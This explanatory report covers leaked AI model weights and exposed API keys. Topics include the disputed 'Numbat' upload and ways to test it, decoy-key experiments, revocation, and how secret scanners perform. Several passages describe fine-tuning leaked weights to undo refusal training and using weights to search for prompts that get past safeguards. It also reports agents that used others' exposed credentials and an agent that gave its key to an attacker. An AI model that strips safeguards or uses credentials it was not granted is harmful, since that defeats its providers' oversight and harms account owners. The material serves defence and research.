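People also call it a leak when someone gains unauthorized access to a model that still runs on the developer's computers. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was investigating a report that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. The outsiders reportedly still had access when the story appeared.

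Anthropic could end that access by closing the accounts or connections the group used. It could also check its records to see what the group had asked the model to do. A developer can do neither when outsiders have the weights, because they can run the model on their own computers, even after the developer has retired it.

People who have a model's weights can also alter the model. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to turn the smallest LLaMA model into one that follows instructions. They used *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Some AI services let customers fine-tune a model too, but the developer can inspect the examples and reject the result.

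OpenAI tested this risk before releasing gpt-oss. As an attacker might, it fine-tuned the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data to make versions that did not refuse requests, then measured what they could do. Three groups of outside experts reviewed the method. Neither version reached the level OpenAI classes as "high" capability, and OpenAI says these findings informed its decision to publish the weights. A developer that publishes weights by accident may not have run such a test, or may have run it and decided against a release.

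Having the weights also makes it easier to attack the version that the developer still runs. An attacker can use them to calculate how small changes to a prompt affect the answer, and so search for prompts that get past the model's safeguards. Some of these prompts may work on the developer's service too.

Hardware is the main practical limit on running downloaded weights. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, which a small company can rent. The largest models need many such processors, so a private individual who downloaded one might be unable to run it at a useful speed, but a government or a large company could.

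### The size of the files

The size of a model's weights depends on the number of parameters and on how many bits the file uses for each:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter and then round the numbers so that each takes up less space, which is called *quantization*. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, in a 4-bit format called MXFP4:

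117 billion × 4 / 8 = 58.5 billion bytes, or 58.5 gigabytes

MXFP4 also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters, which adds a quarter of a bit per parameter and brings the total to about 62 gigabytes. The real files are slightly larger because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits per parameter.

Internet speeds are measured in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so 62 gigabytes is 496 gigabits. At one gigabit per second, a speed that many homes and offices can get, the transfer takes a little over eight minutes.

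The table also includes Numbat, an upload from autumn 2026 that its anonymous publisher presented as an unreleased Anthropic model.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size | Transfer time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, largest version | 65 billion | 16 | 130 GB | 17 minutes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 4.25 | 62 GB | 8 minutes |
| gpt-oss-120b, if stored in 16 bits | 117 billion | 16 | 234 GB | 31 minutes |
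| Numbat, as claimed | 14 trillion | 4.4 | 7.72 TB | 17 hours |

Someone could therefore copy a model like gpt-oss-120b before its developer had time to act on a report of the mistake. Copying a model of Numbat's claimed size over the same connection would take most of a day, which gives the developer some chance to notice and cut off access. But a data-centre server may have a connection ten times as fast, which would reduce the time to less than two hours.

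### Why developers cannot recall weights

A developer cannot revoke a leaked weights file the way it can revoke an access key, because the program that runs the model reads the weights from disk and never has to contact the developer.

The developer can ask websites to take down their copies, as Meta did with LLaMA. This makes the weights harder to find, which may be worth doing if few people have downloaded them, but it doesn't remove copies on private computers. If the weights are shared by torrent, there may be no central copy to take down, because the people who have the file supply it to each other.

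A website could try to block new uploads of the same file by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. However, changing a single number in the file changes its hash. Users routinely quantize models or convert them to other formats, so they could easily upload a blocked model again with a different hash.

Copyright law gives developers some power over websites that host their weights, but less if they have already permitted copying. Microsoft's researchers had published WizardLM-2 under a licence that let anyone redistribute it, so people who had downloaded it could reasonably argue that they were allowed to repost it. A company whose weights leaked without a licence would be in a stronger position against a website, though not against an anonymous user who had kept a copy.

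Anthropic also withdrew Claude Code too late to prevent copying. In *The Claude Code Source Leak*, the developer Alex Kim (2026) says he was one of many people who had already copied the code. Leaked code loses some of its value as the developer changes the program, and leaked weights lose some of theirs as better models appear. This may protect a developer more than any takedown, but it doesn't prevent harm in the meantime.

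### The Numbat upload

By early November 2026, the user burner22 had published in *numbat* what the model card describes as a checkpoint of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model. According to the card, the model has about 14 trillion parameters in 114 layers, with 1,224 experts, and the checkpoint comes from step 1,830,000 of a training run of about 1.96 million steps. The weights are in 772 files totaling 7.72 terabytes.

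凤凰网 announced a leak in its headline, but its article noted that nobody had independently verified that the weights were Anthropic's. burner22 refused to explain where the files came from. Even if Numbat was genuine, it was probably not published by accident, because the card describes a checkpoint "pulled mid-pretraining", which suggests that somebody took it on purpose.

burner22 gives several reasons to believe the claim, none of them strong. One is that the name Numbat appears in the Claude Code source. This is true. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* quotes a comment in which Anthropic's developers remind themselves to remove a section "when we launch numbat", and *Inside Claude Code* also lists Numbat as an unreleased model. But the code had been public since March, so anyone who wanted to invent an Anthropic model could have picked the name from it.

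burner22 also argues that the design is what one would expect of such a model. A forger would naturally choose a plausible design, and Anthropic has not published the real one for comparison. The remaining reasons are that the file sizes add up and that the numbers follow the rules of their format. A program that generates fake weights could easily meet both conditions.

### Checking the size and contents

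An obvious first check is whether 14 trillion parameters would fit in 7.72 terabytes. The files use NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia with an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 parameters, so each parameter takes up about 4.5 bits:

7.72 trillion bytes × 8 / 4.5 ≈ 13.7 trillion parameters

That rounds to 14 trillion, so the sizes are consistent. Hugging Face's page shows only 6.8 trillion parameters, apparently because NVFP4 files usually pack two parameters into each byte and Hugging Face counted each of these bytes as one parameter.

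Passing this check is weak evidence, because a forger can do the same sum. The command in the card's "verification" section provides even weaker evidence. It prints the total size from an index file, a text file that burner22 supplied, and would print the same number if the other files were empty.

A joke upload called *leviathan 19t* shows how little data someone needs to upload to list an enormous model. It lists 19 trillion parameters in 9.5 terabytes, and every byte is zero. Hugging Face's storage system detects identical blocks of data and transfers each only once, so the upload required a few hundred kilobytes of traffic. In the Hugging Face discussion *Spam*, Anuragog311 complained that a model of nearly 10 terabytes was wasting storage. Its creator replied that the all-zero model took up 28 megabytes on the company's servers.

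Anyone testing Numbat could therefore check whether the files contain different data throughout by downloading a few of the 772, at about 10 gigabytes each, and looking for zeros or repeated blocks. A forger who filled one file with random numbers and copied it 771 times would fail this test.

Someone who filled every file with fresh random numbers would pass, but trained weights don't look random. Training stores patterns in a model's *matrices*, the tables of numbers by which it multiplies its input. These patterns show up in a matrix's *singular values*, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. For a large matrix of independent random numbers with m rows, n columns and standard deviation σ, mathematicians can predict the biggest one:

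largest singular value ≈ σ(√m + √n)

For a random matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, the limit on singular values is about 181σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the entries. Trained matrices usually have some singular values well above that limit. Testers could also check whether words with related meanings have similar entries in the table that converts text into numbers. These checks could run on ordinary hardware because testers would only need to examine one matrix at a time.

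A forger could still copy a public model's weights into the new files, perhaps with small changes, and the matrices would look trained because they came from a trained model. To catch this, testers would have to compare the matrices with those of known open-weight models, since a modified copy is usually much closer to its original than to a separately trained model.

### Checking how the model behaves

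The most informative test is to run the model. Just holding Numbat's weights would take at least 97 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so few people could use it as a chatbot. But a tester could run it very slowly on one well-equipped computer by loading its layers, which average about 68 gigabytes, from disk one at a time.

Running the model once on a page of text would show whether it had learned anything. Numbat's vocabulary contains 131,072 tokens (chunks of text). A model that has learned nothing can do no better than give each token an equal chance of coming next, which gives a prediction error of log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits per token. A well-trained model's error on ordinary English is only a few bits per token. An error close to 17 bits would mean that either the weights or the program running them was useless.

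A good score would show that somebody had trained the model, but not that Anthropic had. Testers identified miqu partly by comparing its answers with those of Mistral's service. burner22 says the Numbat checkpoint has not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If so, its answers would probably differ from Claude's, which would make the same comparison harder. This is plausible for an unfinished model, but a forger could also make the claim to explain why the answers don't match.

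Running the files is a security risk. The weights are in the Safetensors format, which can't run code, but the model also needs burner22's own Python program. The instructions on the card use the *trust_remote_code* option, which lets that program run on the user's computer. Nothing in the reports suggests that the program is malicious. But a supposed leak of a famous model would be good bait for researchers with valuable files and passwords, so it is safer to read the code first and run it on an isolated machine.

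### How the Numbat claim ended

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that the weights came from Anthropic. Anthropic is best placed to settle the question, because it can compare the files with its own checkpoints. The repository was still on Hugging Face when its page showed 5,846 downloads in the previous month. Hugging Face generally counts requests for small files such as the configuration, so that number doesn't show how many people have all 7.72 terabytes.

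Numbat is probably a fake. Anthropic sent takedown notices for thousands of copies of Claude Code's source, and would have had much more reason to remove the weights of its next flagship model. The card also says the weights are in a 4-bit format because Anthropic's staff test checkpoints on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, but Nvidia designed that format, NVFP4, for its own chips. Neither point is proof, since software can convert between formats and Anthropic might have stayed quiet to avoid confirming a real leak. A published result from the tests above would be much better evidence.

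### No confirmed accident with a closed frontier model

No leading AI company is publicly confirmed to have accidentally published the weights of a *frontier model* (one of the most capable of its time) that it meant to keep closed. If such weights had spread widely, users would probably have recognized them. Users suspected within days that miqu came from Mistral, and Mistral soon confirmed it. The absence of a known case is therefore fairly good evidence that no closed frontier model is circulating widely because of an accident.

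The lack of public reports is much weaker evidence that no such model has ever been exposed. A company that cuts off access before the weights spread has little reason to announce the mistake, and without detailed logs it may not know whether anyone downloaded them. Someone who found the weights might also keep them private. Less prominent models have certainly been accessible to strangers. For example, a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models.

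The record is also short. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies had each faced a 10% chance of such an accident every year for four years. The chance that none of them had one would be

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

or about one in eight. A clean record among so few companies is thus compatible with a risk that most of them would consider far too high.

The size of frontier models prevents some accidents, since nobody could add Numbat's 7.72 terabytes to an npm package without noticing. But a signed link or a changed setting can expose stored files without a new upload. The storage account that Microsoft's researchers opened to the public held 38 terabytes, almost five times the size of Numbat.

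## How exposed material is found, copied and revoked

The owner of a published key has to revoke it before somebody misuses it. Many people and programs constantly search public files for keys. Some warn the owner, while others use the key or sell it.

### Who looks for exposed keys

Platforms scan what their users publish. GitHub searches public repositories for strings in formats that its partner companies have registered, and reports each match to the company that issued it. GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026) gives the example of Resend, an email service, which can revoke a reported key or warn the customer. Anthropic automatically deactivates any Claude key that GitHub reports, then emails the user.

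Security firms search many of the same files. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, monitors new commits on public GitHub and emails the author if it finds a secret. It sent 2.5 million of these free warnings in 2025.

Criminals want keys to paid AI services because they can resell the access. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group, Storm-2139, that collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into AI services. The group altered what the services would do and sold access along with instructions for making harmful content, such as sexual images of people without their consent.

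Exposed keys are only one source for this trade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) summarizes an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers, mostly in China, who pool keys and sell discounted access. They get much of their supply by abusing free trials, routing requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots, or paying with stolen credit cards.

AI agents can also obtain exposed keys. OpenAI (2026) said its agents used other people's publicly exposed credentials during the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face.

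### How many secrets appear, and how long they last

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) provides the longest series of counts. The company found 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024 and up from about 11 million in 2021. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81% from 2024.

The overall growth mostly reflects the growth of GitHub. Public commits rose by 43% in 2025, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. But keys for AI services increased faster than commits. GitGuardian found 113,000 new keys for DeepSeek alone, and thinks keys for new services are more likely to get past GitHub's *push protection*, which blocks uploads containing secrets it recognizes. Over the year, commits written with Claude Code leaked secrets about twice as often as average, but by December their rate had fallen to about that of human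 programmers.

The total of 28.6 million can include secrets that are not live. For types of secret that often cause false alarms, GitGuardian counts only those it judges valid when they first appear. It counts types with a distinctive format without this check.

GitGuardian also retests old secrets. In January 2026, 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked, as did 66% of those from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. Most of the secrets that stopped working therefore seem to have done so fairly soon after the leak. The share of 2022 secrets that still worked fell by only about five percentage points during 2025.

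An older study, Leon's *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, covers the first month in more detail. It tracked 10,000 live secrets that appeared on GitHub in autumn 2023. Owners who revoked a secret were most likely to do so in the first three days, and 74% of the secrets still worked after 31 days, when the study ended. That is too short a period to support the "never" in the title, but GitGuardian's figures suggest that most of those secrets probably did keep working for years.

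### Experiments with decoy keys

Researchers can measure how quickly thieves act by publishing a decoy key and recording each attempt to use it. The key belongs to an account with nothing of value in it, and usually has almost no permissions.

Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) is the most relevant experiment for research groups because it imitates a team accidentally making a private repository public. Codatus put an Amazon cloud key in each of 75 GitHub repositories, then made 15 repositories public for each of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours. The first outsider used a key after six minutes, and most first uses came after about eight. No outsider reached the repositories that were public for only 60 seconds.

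Outsiders used the keys 139 times. Of these uses, 126 came from a single operation on two rented servers, which only checked whether keys in 32 repositories still worked. Another program made the same check once in each of eight repositories. The remaining five uses came from someone who tried to list the computers and databases in the account. At least 33 of the 75 keys had no outside use, so an exposed key can escape notice, at least for a few hours.

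Codatus is developing a product that warns teams when a repository becomes public, so alarming results are good for its business. But it reported the harmless checks separately from the one more serious intrusion. A single operation made most of the checks, so the number of attempts is a poor guide to the number of thieves.

In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, a security researcher who blogs as hrbrmstr (2026) describes how he and a colleague, Glenn Thorpe, put decoy keys in .env files on web servers that looked like developers' machines. Over six days in August and September 2026, an automated tool took 52 sets of keys. It requested files by the names that AI coding tools use for their settings, and disguised many of its requests as coming from AI companies' crawlers.

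Twice, somebody tried a stolen decoy key on Amazon's AI service ten seconds after taking it. Both times they requested Amazon's cheapest text model, perhaps to test whether the key was worth selling. The decoys' permissions blocked every request. The ten seconds are measured from the theft, not from when the key became public, so they are not directly comparable with Codatus' six minutes.

The security company Entro deliberately posted working keys with limited permissions on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. Cabra, in *LLMjacking in the Wild*, reports that the first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes at the fastest. One intruder checked the account's spending, and another listed the AI models available to it. Intruders then tried hundreds of times to run models, but every attempt failed.

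Earlier tests show that attackers find exposed keys much faster on some websites than on others. In 2024, Clutch Security left Amazon keys on more than a dozen sites. According to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024), attackers used the keys on GitHub and Docker Hub within minutes, on PyPI and Pastebin within hours, and on GitLab and Reddit after one to five days. Nobody used the keys on npm, but in an earlier test, described in ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds*, somebody found a key there in less than a minute. Results for a single site evidently vary a lot, probably because each test used few keys and thieves change where they look.

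None of these experiments put decoys on Hugging Face, so we don't know how quickly thieves find keys there. The best assumption for GitHub is that somebody will try an exposed key within ten minutes.

### Why revocation works and deletion doesn't

A provider checks a key whenever someone uses it, so once the provider revokes the key, every copy stops working.

Deleting a file leaves copies of the key in the repository's history, in forks, on *mirrors* (other websites that host the same files) and on the computers of people who downloaded it. Truffle Security has found 64,024 different Amazon keys in 431,875 public places, an average of almost seven places per key. An owner who relied on deletion would have to get every public copy removed, and would still miss any private ones. In Codatus' experiment, 38 of the 139 uses came after the repository was private again.

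A deleted or hidden file can also reappear. El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich saw this happen with a government body's file that contained credentials for 230 storage buckets. The owner restricted access the day after the researchers warned it. Six days later the file was public again, perhaps because an automatic process had uploaded it with the wrong permissions. The owner restricted access again, but had still not revoked the credentials a month later.

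*The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed* (El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich, 2025) reports a search of about nine million files in publicly readable cloud storage, which found 215 working secrets. The researchers identified and warned the owners of 160. In 95 cases the owners acted on the leak, but in 25 of those they only restricted access to the file or bucket and left the secret working. Leon found the same mistake on GitHub, where more than half of the keys that developers took down still worked.

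Published accounts of leaks sometimes add to the confusion, as Ayrey's did with the key in 1,131 datasets. El Yadmani and colleagues consider a fix complete only if the owner revokes the secret and restricts both the file and the bucket. That is sensible for protecting other files in the bucket, but the 33 owners who only revoked the secret had already made it useless.

Deletion is still worthwhile for private data and weights, which nobody can revoke.

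### The three parts of the exposure window

The time between a secret's publication and its revocation has three parts:

exposure window = detection time + notification time + revocation time

Detection ends when someone willing to help notices the secret. Notification ends when a warning reaches the owner or the provider, either of whom can revoke it. Revocation time is how long the recipient then takes to revoke it.

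Suppose a researcher uploads a key to a public GitHub repository. A scanner finds it after one minute, and a warning arrives a minute later. The table compares the outcome if the warning goes to the researcher, who acts after three days, with the outcome if it goes to a provider that revokes keys automatically. The times are illustrative, but three days is fairly quick compared with the response times in Leon's study.

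| | Researcher revokes the key | Provider revokes the key automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Notification | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Revocation | 4,320 minutes (3 days) | 1 minute |
| Exposure window | 4,322 minutes | 3 minutes |

The researcher's delay makes up more than 99.9% of the first window. An instant scanner would save her one minute, which would make no practical difference if a thief tried the key after six minutes. Automatic revocation would disable the key three minutes before that thief tried it.

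Detection takes longest when nobody looks in the right place or when someone misjudges what they find. Microsoft had dismissed its storage link as a false alarm, and the October 2021 version of the link was public for 624 days before Wiz reported it.

Detection was also the slow part in a 2026 case at METR, which tests AI models. METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers had put a dashboard for AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a Google login. A flaw in the code, which an AI had largely written, silently disabled the login and left the dashboard open to the public for several days in March. An attacker asked one of the agents for its key to a company's AI models, and the agent supplied it.

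The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits. METR had not paid for these credits, so it received no bill that could have alerted it, and it could not set a spending limit on the key. Its staff were also accustomed to heavy usage and frequent error messages from their own tests. They replaced the credentials as soon as they realized the usage was not theirs.

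Revoking the stolen key would not have kept the attacker out, because they had also added their own login key to the server. METR took the server offline and found no sign that the attacker had reached anything else. An owner who revokes a key late should also check whether someone has already used it to create another way in.

### Why owners are hard to reach and slow to act

A leaked key usually doesn't include its owner's contact details. El Yadmani and colleagues looked for names, email addresses and web links in the exposed files, then searched sites such as LinkedIn for somebody responsible for security. CSIRT.global, a volunteer group experienced in reporting security flaws, helped them, but they still could not identify the owners of 50 of the 215 secrets.

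They reported those 50 to the cloud companies instead. By the time they submitted their paper, only Amazon had replied, and it said that customers were responsible for fixing such problems.

Owners who received a warning varied widely in how fast they acted. Of the 160 leaks, they dealt with 54 by the day after the warning but took more than 20 days to deal with another 28. Five months after the researchers began sending warnings, owners had done nothing about 65 leaks and had revoked 70 of the secrets, so more than half of the secrets still worked.

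These owners may have been more responsive than most because the researchers checked that every secret worked, had a respected organization send the warning, and followed up if nothing happened. Automatic emails lack these advantages.

Only 20 of the organizations replied, though far more fixed the problem. A company's failure to reply is therefore weak evidence that it ignored a warning, including in the many cases where Wiz got no answer to its reports.

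Some owners know about the leak but are afraid to revoke the key. GitGuardian notes that a single key may be stored in several repositories, in container images, in automatic build systems and by outside suppliers. If the owner revokes it before replacing every copy, some systems that depend on it will stop working. Restricting access to the file is less likely to break the owner's systems, so it can look like a reasonable compromise even though the key still works.

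Other owners have probably forgotten that their account exists. When Truffle Security retested its Amazon keys in August 2026, it could determine the age of 2,903 that still worked. Half of these were more than five years old, and 86% belonged to users who had never created a newer key. Among the accounts whose costs it could read, median spending in July was three cents. Forgotten accounts have little to steal, but a thief can still use them to run up charges. A few accounts are not forgotten, since nine had spent more than $10,000 that month.

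### What revocation by providers changes

A provider can revoke all the affected keys at once without searching for their owners. In 2025, GitGuardian and Google studied leaked *private keys*, which websites use to prove their identity. They compared a million of these keys with public records of *certificates*, the documents that tie a key to a website. About 4.5% of the keys matched certificates that browsers would trust, and 2,600 of those certificates were still valid that September. Anyone with the key to a valid certificate could have impersonated the website it belonged to.

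GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations about these keys, and fewer than 10% replied. It then contacted the companies that had issued the certificates, and they revoked all of them.

Amazon's cloud service is more cautious. When GitHub reports an exposed key, Amazon attaches a *quarantine policy*, which blocks some of the most harmful actions but leaves the key working until the customer revokes it. This avoids breaking a customer's programs without warning, but The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* points out that a thief can still do serious damage under the policy. In Clutch Security's test, attackers with leaked keys could explore the account and gain further permissions despite Amazon's safeguards.

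The quarantine may also come too late. In Codatus' experiment, GitHub reported the keys as soon as the repositories became public, but the quarantine took effect only after 4.5 to 9 hours. By then, thieves had been trying keys for hours. The quarantine eventually covered even the keys in repositories that had been public for only 60 seconds and that no outsider had reached.

Many customers then leave the key in quarantine. Truffle Security found Amazon's quarantine policy on 929 of the 7,590 working keys that belonged to individual users within an account. On 112 of these, the policy was a version that Amazon stopped applying in 2023, so those keys had kept working for years after Amazon warned their owners.

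Automatic revocation suits keys for AI services better than most other keys. A customer whose Claude key stops working can create another in minutes, and the interruption usually does less harm than letting a thief use the account. The decision is harder when a hospital's database or a payment system depends on the key. A provider often can't tell which kind of customer owns a key, but it could check how much each key is used and revoke idle ones first.

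A provider can act on an exposed key only if it issued the key and knows about the exposure. GitHub's reports cover public repositories on GitHub, so Anthropic would not learn from them about a Claude key that appeared only in a paper's source or a Hugging Face dataset. If a research group sets the password for a database on its own server, no outside company can revoke that password.

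## What secret scanners detect and miss

Most secret scanners search a file for strings formatted like keys, then try to discard those that aren't real keys. This works well for common keys in ordinary code, but less well for much of what researchers publish.

### How a scanner works

The scanner first turns the file into plain text. This is trivial for a Python script but harder for a dataset of compressed tables or an archive that contains other archives. If the scanner can't unpack a file, it will probably find nothing in it.

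Next, the scanner compares the text with a list of *patterns* that describe the format of each provider's keys. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pattern for Stripe keys, which matches "sk" or "pk", an underscore, "test" or "live", another underscore, and 10 to 32 letters or digits. Ordinary text rarely fits such a specific pattern. Providers can make their keys easier to detect by choosing a distinctive format. The internet company Cloudflare changed its access tokens for this reason, according to its *API tokens now detectable by secret scanning tools* (2026).

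Other keys have no distinctive beginning. The pattern for a key from Strava, a fitness app, is 40 letters or digits, so a scanner may also require the word "strava" nearby. This check can still produce false matches. TruffleHog flagged "add-a-file-using-the-" as a GitLab token because it was the right length and came soon after the word "gitlab". The text was part of the address of a GitLab help page.

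To find keys in unknown formats, many scanners measure how random a string looks. They usually calculate its *Shannon entropy*:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. The word "password" has eight letters. The letter s appears twice, so its share is 1/4, and each of the other six letters has a share of 1/8:

H = 1/4 × 2 + 6 × 1/8 × 3 = 2.75 bits per character

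The made-up key "q7Zk2VxR9mTb4LwE" has 16 different characters, each with a share of 1/16:

H = 16 × 1/16 × 4 = 4 bits per character

*SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a scanner with a default threshold of 3.5 bits, which would separate these two strings. But the formula ignores the order of the characters, so a long phrase can score as high as a key. Basak and colleagues compare "ThisIsAReallyLongString", which scores 4.09 bits, with a random-looking string of 47 characters, which scores 4.12. They report the higher score for the phrase, apparently by mistake, but the two scores are too close for any threshold to be reliable.

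The scanner then discards likely placeholders, such as "your_api_key" or a Stripe key that ends in a row of ones. A strict filter may also discard real passwords that are weak.

Finally, some scanners test whether each remaining string is live by sending it to the provider in a harmless request, such as asking which account it belongs to. A test can fail for technical reasons, such as a network error, so a failure doesn't prove that the string is inactive. Scanners can't test some secrets, such as the password for a database that is reachable only from a university's own network.

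### Hashes and encoded images

Many harmless strings look as random as keys. Git identifies each commit by a hash of 40 hexadecimal characters. Such a hash typically has about 3.7 bits of entropy per character, and it also fits the pattern for a Strava key. Basak and colleagues found many commit IDs among the scanners' false alarms. Datasets often contain hashes too, because their creators use hashes to identify files or find duplicates.

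Encoded images can also cause false alarms. A notebook stores its charts as Base64 text, so a 100-kilobyte chart becomes about 133,000 characters. Amazon's secret keys are 40 characters long, use the same characters as Base64 and have no fixed prefix. Any 40-character piece of the chart could match unless the scanner also checks the text around it.

### Why false alarms can outnumber real keys

*Precision* is the share of a scanner's alarms that are real secrets, and *recall* is the share of real secrets it finds. Precision depends heavily on how rare secrets are in the files.

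Suppose a large dataset contains 100 million strings that look a little like keys, of which 1,000 are live. A scanner flags 90% of the live keys and only 0.1% of the other strings. It finds 900 keys but also raises about 100,000 false alarms:

precision = 900 / (900 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9%

Somebody reviewing the alarms by hand would have to check about 112 for each live key. Suppose the scanner tests every flagged string with its provider. The providers reject all the false alarms, but 5% of the tests on live keys fail for technical reasons.

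| | Before testing | After testing |
|---|---|---|
| Live keys reported | 900 | 855 |
| False alarms | About 100,000 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 100% |
| Recall | 90% | 85.5% |

At ten requests a second, the tests would take less than three hours. Testing therefore makes it practical to search very large datasets, as Ayrey's team did on Hugging Face. However, the scanner no longer reports secrets that it can't test.

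### Measured performance

In the largest independent comparison, Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on SecretBench, a collection of 818 public GitHub repositories. Its makers had checked 97,479 suspicious strings by hand and judged 15,084 to be real secrets, whether or not they still worked.

GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, 75%, but found only 36% of the distinct secrets. Gitleaks, a free scanner, had the highest recall, 88%, with a precision of 46%. Five of the nine scanners had a precision below 7%. One commercial product, SpectralOps, raised about 1.5 million alarms, of which fewer than 5,000 were real.

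The scanners also missed different secrets. TruffleHog found 98% of the secrets in database and server addresses but only 17% of the passwords, while Gitleaks found 41% of the secrets in addresses and 85% of the passwords. Running both would catch more than either alone. All the recall figures are probably too high, because SecretBench contains only strings that matched at least one of 761 patterns, and missing a secret that fits none of them doesn't lower a scanner's recall.

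Three tests from 2026 included newer versions of these tools. *IssueGuard* (2026) used GitHub issues, which are messages reporting software problems. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) generated artificial keys of ten types and mixed them with harmless text. Gorijala used 198 values from one organization's websites.

| Test | Material | TruffleHog: precision, recall | Gitleaks: precision, recall |
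|---|---|---|---|
| Basak and colleagues | Code repositories | 6%, 52% | 46%, 88% |
| *IssueGuard* | GitHub issues | 55%, 94% | 49%, 90% |
| Mishra | Artificial keys | 100%, 60% | 100%, 80–90% |
| Gorijala | Website code | 90%, 36% | Not tested |

The choice of test material probably explains much of this variation. Mishra put each key in its own file and stopped TruffleHog from checking keys with their providers. An Amazon key has two parts, an ID and a secret, and TruffleHog missed every part that appeared without the other. When several credentials shared a file, its detection rate rose to 100% for the types it covers. In Gorijala's test, 37 of the 198 values were encrypted settings, which only Gorijala's own scanner could decrypt, and another 40 were not secrets by themselves.

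Mishra's results also show that artificial text can be a misleading test of secret scanners. Gitleaks and TruffleHog raised no false alarms on it, but each flagged more than 60 strings in four real software projects, where Mishra found no sign of a live secret. Many of these strings were test examples in Mishra's own scanner.

None of these tests focused on datasets, notebooks or paper sources, so they are only a rough guide to how well a scanner would find secrets in a research release.

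One of Mishra's findings could matter for datasets, though. Version 8.21.2 of Gitleaks missed six types of key, including Amazon's and Stripe's, when the next character was a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand. Its patterns listed the characters that could follow a key but omitted these. Commas often come straight after values in comma-separated tables, and ampersands often follow keys in web addresses.

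Such mistakes are easy to make. Mishra's own scanner missed every SendGrid key that ended in a hyphen, about one key in 64. With one plausible fix, the scanner caught these keys but missed keys that were followed by a hyphen in the text. Mishra noticed the new problem only by running more tests.

### Adding language models

A person can often recognize a placeholder from the surrounding code, and so can a language model. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, combined this approach with ordinary pattern matching. They gave a model each suspicious string in SecretBench, with about 200 characters of the surrounding code, and asked whether the string was a secret.

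Researchers trained several small open models on 12,000 secrets and 12,000 harmless strings, then tested them on 1,500 of each. The best, Llama 3.1 8B, found 1,463 of the 1,500 secrets and raised four false alarms, for a recall of 97.5% and a precision of 99.7%. GPT-4o, which the researchers gave a few examples but did not train for the task, had a recall of 95% and a precision of 93%.

These scores are too optimistic for real use, partly because half the test strings were secrets. If only one string in a thousand were a secret, a million strings would contain 1,000 secrets, and the same error rates would give:

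precision = 975 / (975 + 2,664) ≈ 27%

SecretBench's 15,084 real secrets include only 4,457 different ones, so many of the test secrets also appeared in the training data unless the researchers kept copies together when they split the dataset. And because the strings were selected using patterns, the model could not find any secret that the patterns missed.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Rahman and colleagues approve of the model ignoring a login function that accepted the password "password", because the string was too simple to be a secret. On a running server, that string would be a real, easily guessed password.

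Despite these limits, a model could be a useful filter. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' keyword search of ChatGPT conversations had a precision of at least 8%, and a much simpler classifier raised it to 53%. Models are most useful for passwords and other secrets that a scanner can't test with a provider.

Running time depends on how much the model has to read. Rahman and colleagues' model took 0.19 seconds per string on one graphics card, so it could check the 100,900 alarms in the earlier example in a little over five hours. Reading whole files takes much longer. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), models on a local server each took about a minute per file to read 224 files. At that speed, a single machine would need more than 350 years to read the 187 million files in Ayrey's scan. The models also often raised false alarms about code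 that loads a key from an .env file.

More capable models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Having a model read everything in a single paper or small repository is already affordable, as Dubniczky and colleagues' search of LaTeX comments showed. For a very large dataset, it makes more sense to use pattern matching to select strings first and accept that it will miss some secrets.

### Blind spots in research artifacts

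Researchers often use new AI services, and scanners can be slow to add these companies' keys. GitHub began blocking keys for the AI company Cohere by default in March 2026 (GitHub, *Secret scanning pattern updates*, 2026) and Mistral's keys in August (GitHub, *Secret scanning coverage updates*, 2026). Mistral was already selling access to its models in January 2024. GitHub may have recognized the keys earlier without blocking them.

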